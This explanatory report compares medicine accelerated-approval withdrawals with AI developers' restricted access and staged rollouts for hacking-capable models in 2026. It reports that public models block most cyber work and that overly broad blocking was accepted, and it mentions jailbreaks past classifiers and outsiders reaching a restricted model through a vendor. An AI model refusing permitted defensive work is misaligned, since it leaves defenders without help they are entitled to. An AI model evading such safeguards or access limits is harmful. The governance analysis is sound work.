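Regulators withdraw approvals much more often in the United States than in Europe. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 US accelerated approvals for cancer between 1992 and 2022 and found that 30 had ended in withdrawal by August 2024. The table compares this record with the other groups of approvals.

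| Source | Approvals covered | Still provisional | Converted | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | EU, all medicines, 2006–2016 | 17 of 30 | 11 | 2 (commercial reasons) |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | EU, cancer, 2017–2022 | 14 of 26 | 10 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | US, cancer, 2013–2017 | 7 of 46 | 29 | 10 |
| Tibau and colleagues | US, cancer, 1992–2022 | 34 of 166 | 102 | 30 |

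Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. The US figures count each use of a drug separately, so they include withdrawals of a single use even when the drug stays on sale for others, while the EU figures count whole medicines. Rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, is among the ten European conversions even though a confirmatory trial found no survival advantage over chemotherapy. In 2022 the EU removed the use that the trial had tested, but it kept the drug's authorisation for another use and converted it that November. Many of the recent European drugs had also been on the market for only a few years when the researchers stopped counting.

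Another possible explanation is that European regulators reject more of the weak drugs at the start. The European Medicines Agency's review also covers 22 unsuccessful applications that its committee had considered for conditional approval, and in 19 of them the committee found that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. However, *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014* (Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues, 2022) found that delays in the required studies often did not affect a drug's chance of permanent authorisation. If so, companies have little reason to fear missing a deadline.

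The FDA has become more willing to withdraw cancer approvals. In its own review of 93 cancer approvals granted up to May 2017, 5% had been withdrawn for unproven efficacy, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Tibau and colleagues, who covered a longer period, found that 18% had been. Withdrawal has been rare outside cancer. Of 57 non-cancer accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2018, the FDA had converted three-quarters to regular approval and withdrawn one for lack of efficacy, more than 11 years after approving it.

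Withdrawals may also have become faster, but the evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. Part of the fall is probably an artefact of shorter follow-up, because 9.9 years had not yet passed since the FDA's 2017 approvals when the study was done. Seven approvals were still unresolved, and any later withdrawals among them would raise the average. The 23 withdrawn US cancer approvals that rested on trials without a comparison group took a mean of 5 years to withdraw, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years.

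These times start from approval, so they include the years before anyone knew the drug would fail. Individual cases show how long regulators take to act after a bad result.

Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, lost its European authorisation fairly quickly. The EU approved it conditionally in August 2020, based on a trial in which about a third of patients responded. In November 2022, its maker, GSK, announced that a larger trial had failed to show that Blenrep held off the disease for longer than an existing treatment, and began withdrawing the drug in the United States. The EU agency's committee recommended against renewal, and Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues date the end of the authorisation to December 14, 2023, about 13 months after the bad result. The yearly renewal allowed regulators to act before the last of Blenrep's obligations came due in July 2024. In 2025 the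 EU approved the drug again, in combination with other medicines, after new trials succeeded.

Translarna stayed on the European market much longer. It treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and the EU approved it conditionally in 2014. In November 2016, the agency's committee concluded that the required study had not confirmed a positive balance of benefit and risk. It recommended a new obligation to collect more data rather than an end to the authorisation. A second trial missed its main goal in 2022, and the Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, more than eight years after the committee's first finding. The committee was probably more reluctant to act because these boys had very few other drugs available, unlike patients with myeloma.

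In the United States, the company can also slow a withdrawal by contesting it. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In March 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women showed that it did not reduce premature births or improve the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company objected, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, four years after the trial result.

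The latest US case is Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer that received accelerated approval in 2020. The FDA withdrew this approval on September 30, 2026, after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors can still prescribe the drug as maintenance treatment together with another medicine, because the FDA approved that use separately in October 2025.

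Many patients take a drug before regulators withdraw it. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* covers 4,342 patients with five kinds of cancer for which the FDA approved drugs and later withdrew them. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of the treatments these patients started were drugs that later lost approval. The share was 36% before the negative trial results appeared and 16% between their publication and the withdrawal. Doctors responded to the evidence before the regulator did, but many kept prescribing the drugs until the approval ended.

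### The US reform of December 2022

Congress responded to these delays in December 2022. The FDA may now require "as appropriate" that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The agency must also set the conditions for the trial by the day of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and other milestones, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The FDA has said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible.

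The law also simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs. An FDA spokesperson said the changes let the agency act more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

A company could technically start a trial by registering it and recruiting nobody. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) addresses this problem. According to Sava (2025), a trial needs a target completion date, evidence of progress and patients who have begun to enrol to count as under way. The guidance is not binding, and the law lets the FDA decide when to require an early start.

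The best evidence for the reform comes from Tibau and colleagues' comparison of the 102 approvals that the FDA had converted. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. The difference was about the same when the researchers included the withdrawn drugs.

Starting a trial early usually saves time, but that may not explain the whole difference. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, and Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a proven survival benefit reached regular approval in 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Requiring companies to start early will not make weak drugs work. The finding also makes a long delay a warning sign that doctors can take into account before the results arrive.

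The reform also has limited room to speed up confirmation, because most companies were already starting their confirmatory trials early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval for 100 of 133 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted or withdrew. The rule on early starts would therefore mainly have affected the other quarter. It is too soon to measure the effect directly, since the drugs approved under the new law have been on the market for less than four years.

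### What patients gained from earlier access

The delays and failures must be weighed against the benefit of getting good drugs sooner. Naci and colleagues estimated this benefit for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. For 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020, they used insurance claims to estimate how many people received each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval. They combined these numbers with trial results to estimate how much longer patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment.

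About 179,000 people received early access, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. The average was about five months each, but few patients gained close to that amount. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. The researchers estimated no gain for 41 of the 90 approvals and a loss for four. Only ten approvals gave patients an average of six months or more.

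Some of these estimates depend on strong assumptions. The researchers assumed that drugs without survival data did not extend life, which may understate the benefit. They also applied clinical trial results to all Medicare patients. If trial participants were younger and healthier, the real gains may have been smaller. They did not count the side effects of drugs that did not work, or the relief that some drugs may have given without extending life.

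About 30,000 people, or 17%, received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. By 2020 the share had risen to 26%. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $2.9 billion for uses that later lost their approval. The total came to about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists commonly use as the limit for good value.

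Long waits for a final decision made early access worse value for money. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained. In breast cancer, drugs with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach a final decision, while drugs without one took 36 months. More patients therefore received the ineffective drugs during early access, and the 31,000 breast cancer patients in the study gained only about 1,650 years of life in total.

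## Restricted access: limiting who may use a model and for what

In 2026, AI developers who were unsure of their safeguards mostly limited who could use a model or what it would do, rather than setting deadlines for the missing evidence as medicines regulators do. Restriction by user means that only people and organisations the developer has vetted can use the model. Restriction by function lets many people use the model but blocks its riskiest abilities, or gives them only a finished result such as a software patch.

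In *Structured access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. The developer can then limit what people do with the model and stop them from removing the limits. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman described six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and downloadable models in between.

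### Three purposes

A developer may restrict access to make up for safeguards that are not yet good enough. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a new model for a serious cyberattack. A release to 100 million people would reach about 1,000 such attackers, and the safeguards would have to stop nearly all of them. A release to 5,000 people picked at random would have only about a 5% chance of reaching even one, and vetting should lower that further. Safeguards too weak for the large release may therefore be adequate for the small one. Such a restriction should end when the safeguards are adequate for general release, so the developer needs to say what would count as adequate.

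Another purpose is to give defenders a head start. If banks and the makers of operating systems can use a powerful model before criminals have anything similar, they can find and fix flaws in their systems first. This reason would hold even if the developer's own safeguards were perfect, because another company may soon release a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called this period a "defender's window". It ends when similar models become widely available, and its success depends on how much defenders have fixed by then.

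Restricted access can also work as a permanent licence for dual-use work, which protects or harms people depending on who does it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Even a very accurate classifier cannot determine from the words alone whether the code is hers. Biology raises the same problem, and OpenAI asks applicants to its trusted access programme in that field for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Such licences would still be needed if safeguards improved, just as controls on who receives thalidomide would still be needed if there were more data on the drug.

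Companies often pursue several of these purposes at once, which makes it hard to tell when a restriction should end. A developer whose safeguards have improved can say that defenders still need more time. When rivals catch up and defenders lose their head start, it can say that the work is dual-use and needs a licence. Each reason may be sound, but a developer can avoid deciding whether its safeguards are adequate for a wider release by switching between them.

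### How vetted access works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, while Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers on October 6, 2026. Google's similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, offers vetted defenders one of its leading models without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

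Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* first have to prove who they are. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe the security work they want to do.

Applicants who want to simulate attacks must provide more evidence. A company's own testing team has to document its employer's security programme, name the programme's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also demonstrate its skill, for example through professional certificates or published research. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. These applicants must also attest that they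 run background checks and use devices the organisation controls.

The company then assigns each applicant to a tier. Anthropic's three tiers differ as follows.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
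| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Once a user is approved, developers can make the model refuse less by loosening the classifiers around it, the refusals they trained into it, or both. The effects differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's general model completed 1.5% of them with its usual guardrails. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer guardrails but keeps the trained refusals, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the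 outer guardrails makes almost no difference on this kind of request because the model still refuses. The test does not measure ordinary defensive work, which is Blue's intended use.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of the different levels of access. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in some web software. The default model refuses. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration but will not run it against a live website. The specialised cyber model builds a tool for the live test and tries it on a local copy. The request does not prove that the user may attack the website she names, so OpenAI relies on having vetted her, on her promise to test only authorised systems, and on monitoring.

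Even organisations in Anthropic's highest access tier may not use its models for extortion, the mass destruction of data or attacks that cause physical damage.

The programmes also limit how far users can pass access on, because doing so adds people whom the developer has not vetted. When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI banned approved users from reselling access or building it into products for customers. It relaxed this rule in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved security firms can now use the models in their products and their work for clients, but the clients do not get access to the models. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers to customers. It accepts applications for services in which customers receive only finished work, and for defensive products in which they cannot direct the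 model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

Finally, the developer can take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove participants who serve customers without approval. If an organisation that uses Red Team or Specialized Access through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose access until it complies. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can see how they use the model and notice misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns of limits on the company's more permissive models where OpenAI can see little of who is using them or why, particularly on other companies' platforms.

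### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's best-known use of restricted access began on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In tests, the model reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working exploit on the first attempt 83.1% of the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

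Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for them to scan their own code and open-source software.

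Glasswing was partly a substitute for missing safeguards. Anthropic eventually wanted to offer models of this kind to all its users, but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to refine on a less capable model. The programme was also meant to give defenders a head start. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would probably have similar models within six to 18 months. He also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version generally.

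Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. The promise resembles a specific obligation in medicines law, though Anthropic named no consequence for missing the date. It published a first update in May.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model like Mythos, and that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had either.

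### The split into Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with an older, weaker model answering requests on the riskiest topics. Organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards.

On June 2, Anthropic described the challenge as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. It probably did not solve the whole problem in seven days. Fable 5's safeguards gave up much of the precision, because Anthropic accepted overly broad blocking to release the model sooner. It could do this partly because professionals who needed the blocked abilities might get them through Mythos 5 instead. Restricting functions and restricting users therefore supported each other.

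The split also let Anthropic match people's access to their work. It planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A criminal who stole one of their accounts would then gain the model's dangerous biology and chemistry abilities, but not its cyber ones.

Anthropic suspended both models for a time that June. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced that the next public version could look for flaws in software but not write exploits for them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to make its cyber safeguards interrupt programmers using its coding tool about 60% less per session. The new restriction helps defenders more than attackers only if turning a flaw into a working attack is still hard, and someone who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 can take it to another company's less restricted model to write the exploit.

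Another method is to let people benefit from the model without giving it instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. This removes the usual route for a jailbreak, since users cannot converse with the model. But a list of flaws in a popular open-source program would also be valuable to an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that condition.

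The main doubt about safeguards differs between these forms of access. For Fable 5, it is whether attackers can get past the classifiers. For Mythos 5, it is whether the vetted users are honest and keep their accounts secure, and for Claude Security, it is the design of the product. The developer must judge whether the safeguards are adequate for each release, but it can collect evidence on each separately, and a problem with one need not end access to the others.

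### What the defenders achieved

By early June, Glasswing partners had used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce, and Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, according to a summary on daily.dev. That was ten times as many as Mozilla had found with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Independent reviewers checked some of these flaws, and 90.6% of those checked were real.

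Repairs came much more slowly. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws but developers had patched only 97, about 6%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. At that rate, patching the rest would have taken well over a year, while Graham thought a rival might catch up in six months. Patching probably sped up later, since developers need time to act on a report, but reports were also still accumulating.

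The security expert Bruce Schneier found the figures suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to check its account. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details. It explained in its May update that researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update their software first. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of a report. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed.

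This answers only part of Schneier's objection. A hash can prove that Anthropic had written a report by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or that the published totals were right. Anthropic could have let independent auditors see the full list under a duty of confidentiality, which would have protected users just as well.

The Japanese security reporter 三村 (2026) writes in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* that the number of verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing had risen to more than 129,000 by October. When it announced a new programme for defenders that month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It offered free scans to open-source projects and sent engineers to help organisations that protect power grids and water systems. In August it had set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits, largely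 to help open-source projects repair flaws.

Defenders seem to repair flaws faster when they control the code. According to CyberScoop, customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while the product still ran on a publicly available model. A company can change its own program the same day, whereas a volunteer who maintains an open-source project has to read a stranger's report, check it and find time to respond. If defenders are limited by how fast they can repair flaws, counting the flaws found overstates the benefit of early access to a model that is better at finding them.

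Defenders also need a new head start with each generation of models, because fixing everything one model can find may still leave them exposed to the next. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that researchers using its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla had searched the browser with Mythos Preview. The researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of these were new. According to Shao, that was more than five times as many exploitable Linux flaws as researchers had found in July with OpenAI's best model at the time.

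The number of flaws that defenders find is only an indirect measure of how many attacks their repairs have prevented, which nobody knows. Patching a flaw that no criminal would have found prevents no attacks, so a long list of repairs may do less good than a single patch that protects a hospital.

### The chance that access leaks

Restriction by user fails if people outside the vetted group get in. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview without permission through a vendor's environment.

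Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. If each of *n* organisations independently has a yearly chance *p* of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, that is about 39% for the 50 organisations that had Mythos Preview in April and about 87% for the 200 that had it by June. Keeping the total below 5% with 200 organisations would require extremely good security at every one, with each having a yearly chance of no more than about one in 3,900.

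Many of the organisations reach the model through the same few cloud platforms and use the same software suppliers, so their risks are not fully independent. If half of each organisation's 1% risk comes from a shared service and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 23% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200, because many of the possible leaks would happen together. But a failure of the shared service would expose every organisation at once, whereas independent leaks are more frequent and smaller.

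The assumption of an equal 1% risk is also doubtful. The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and a regional water utility that joins later may have a much smaller security team. Attackers will look for the least secure partner, and if a method works on one partner, they can try it on the others. Access can also leak through a supplier that isn't on the list of partners, so the number of partners understates the number of ways in.

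A leak of access is usually less serious than a leak of the model's weights. An intruder with a stolen account can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account, whereas the developer cannot revoke a stolen copy of the weights. The 87% is the chance of some unauthorised use, which could last an hour or several months, and most of it might do little damage. To make such use harder, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1, and Anthropic will end the use of long-lived login credentials in its lowest tier on December 15.

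A developer that admits hundreds of organisations should still expect leaks and plan to detect them quickly, so vetting can only partly replace other safeguards. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. If a programme had 100,000 members, each with a 1% yearly risk of a leak, it would average 1,000 leaks a year. At that size, the version for vetted users needs safeguards almost as strong as those on the public version, and the developer must still determine whether they are adequate.

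### Defenders left outside

The most common complaint about restricted access is that it protects the wrong people. The first members of Glasswing were mostly large companies that already had excellent security teams. A small hospital with one technician had no access, though criminals may prefer it as a target. Access also depended on nationality, since Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations at launch.

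Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders outside the programmes also met high refusal rates across the leading public models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that its generally available models "block most cyber work". Defenders who obey the rules could therefore have weaker tools than criminals who have found a jailbreak.

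The best reply is that small organisations use software made by large ones. The hospital probably uses Windows, a common web browser and equipment based on Linux. If Microsoft and the Linux developers find their flaws first, the hospital gets the repairs with its next update, without needing the model. If a developer can admit only 50 organisations, it protects the most people by choosing those whose code runs on the most machines.

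This reply works less well for a hospital that has not updated its systems in years, or whose main weakness is a badly configured network. Attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, so organisations that update slowly may be worse off for a while. They need practical help more than access to the model, and security firms that use the model on their behalf could provide some.

The companies have also widened access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach in April with Anthropic's narrower one. OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only the highest tier received its most permissive model. Anthropic now admits independent researchers and volunteer maintainers who have a paid account to Defense Access, a tier that includes Mythos models.

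Exclusion is easiest to justify when it is short. A small company that waits two months while the makers of its software fix their products may be better off than if everyone had received the model on the same day. Shutting out a competent defender for years is much harder to justify, so a permanent licence should have clear criteria that a small organisation can meet. Anthropic's alternative route for small testing firms is one example.

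### Private companies as gatekeepers

The criteria may be reasonable, but private companies apply them. Anthropic's reasons for refusing an organisation include the legal environment it works in, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Each is a sensible security concern, but together they let one company decide which countries' defenders get its best tools. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides again.

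Anthropic also has commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three sell Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms. Two other launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and may have gained an advantage over competitors who had to wait. Most of these companies would probably be on anyone's list of critical software companies, so their selection does not show that Anthropic chose its partners for the wrong reasons. But outsiders cannot easily tell a security decision from a business decision when the same people make both.

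OpenAI criticised this kind of control in April 2026, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks instead. Clear rules reduce favouritism, but OpenAI wrote them and approves the applicants. It also offered GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers before extending it to the rest. The two companies differ more in how many people they admit than in who decides.

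Restricting access requires someone to decide who may use the model, and the developer knows the model best and can act fastest. In the first weeks of Glasswing, a slow public procedure might have used up much of the head start. The argument for letting the developer decide weakens as the arrangement becomes permanent, because a public body then has time to write criteria and hear appeals.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which adds some public oversight. However, the US government answers to American voters, and it may have reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from a foreign electric utility that is entitled to protect itself.

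Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It could set common criteria for vetting, so a hospital would not have to prove its identity separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It could also hear appeals and inspect the companies' records of leaks. The developers would still run the models and close accounts in an emergency, much as certified pharmacies dispense thalidomide under a regulator's conditions.

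## Staged rollout: widening access step by step

A developer that admits only vetted users still has to decide when to let in everyone else. In a staged rollout, the developer plans for that decision from the start. A stage is a period in which a defined group can use a defined version of the model. A gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next, along with the evidence required to make it.

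### What makes a gate

Before a stage begins, the developer should state which question it will answer, which result would allow the next step, who will decide, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company gives a new model to 5,000 users for a month while hired testers attack it. The gate to the next stage might require that the testers take at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and that staff notice nine out of ten simulated attacks within a day. If either result falls short, the group stays at 5,000. A company that sets no such terms will probably widen access at the end of the month unless something has gone visibly wrong, so the stage delays the release without testing much.

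Developers also stage releases for reasons other than gathering evidence about safeguards. One is to give early users time to fix flaws in their software, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to the makers of critical software. Such a stage can succeed even if nobody learns anything about the safeguards, and the decision to widen access should depend on how many serious flaws the early users have fixed.

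Developers also stage releases when they are short of computing capacity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a very fast version of the company's new model, running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Only select customers could use it while OpenAI expanded capacity. This kind of stage ends when enough chips are running and has no bearing on safety.

Companies tend to describe all of these as phased or limited releases. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a successful jailbreak, a backlog of unpatched software or a lack of chips would have made the stage last longer.

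### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

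OpenAI widened access by releasing larger versions of the model in steps, rather than by admitting more users. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it. Between releases, it considered how easily people could use each size, what misuse it could detect and how soon others would build something similar, but it set no threshold for any of these.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, led by Irene Solaiman, describes what outside researchers learned about the models while OpenAI held back the largest. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. The small difference between the top two scores was useful evidence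 for deciding whether to release the full model, because it suggested that doing so would add little persuasive power. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This was weak evidence that misuse was rare, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did. By November, the decision on the final release also mattered little, since other groups had already published models of similar or greater size. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

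### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Seven years later, the US government adopted the idea for models with strong hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The order describes three steps:

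- The developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

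Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Press accounts often place them before its public release instead, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) does. The order's classified test measures what a model can do, not whether its safeguards are adequate, so it helps to decide which models should go through stages. But the order sets no length for the partner stage and no conditions for public release.

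The rest of the order suggests that its main aim is to give defenders time. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days gives skilled testers a reasonable chance to attack a model's safeguards, but it is a short time for repairing software, as the slow patching in Project Glasswing showed.

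The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, but companies may still feel pressure to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order contains no penalties for companies that stay out, but that they may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials planned to discuss it with industry on August 4, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that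 by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

There is a good reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers who knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tasks might also reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computers. This reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) criticises the lack of public criteria for partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a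 mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for partners, while the agencies still make the final decision. These changes would add some time to each review, but they would let a rejected hospital or software firm find out what it lacked.

### GPT-5.6: from 20 companies to everyone in 13 days

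OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework was finished. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

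OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

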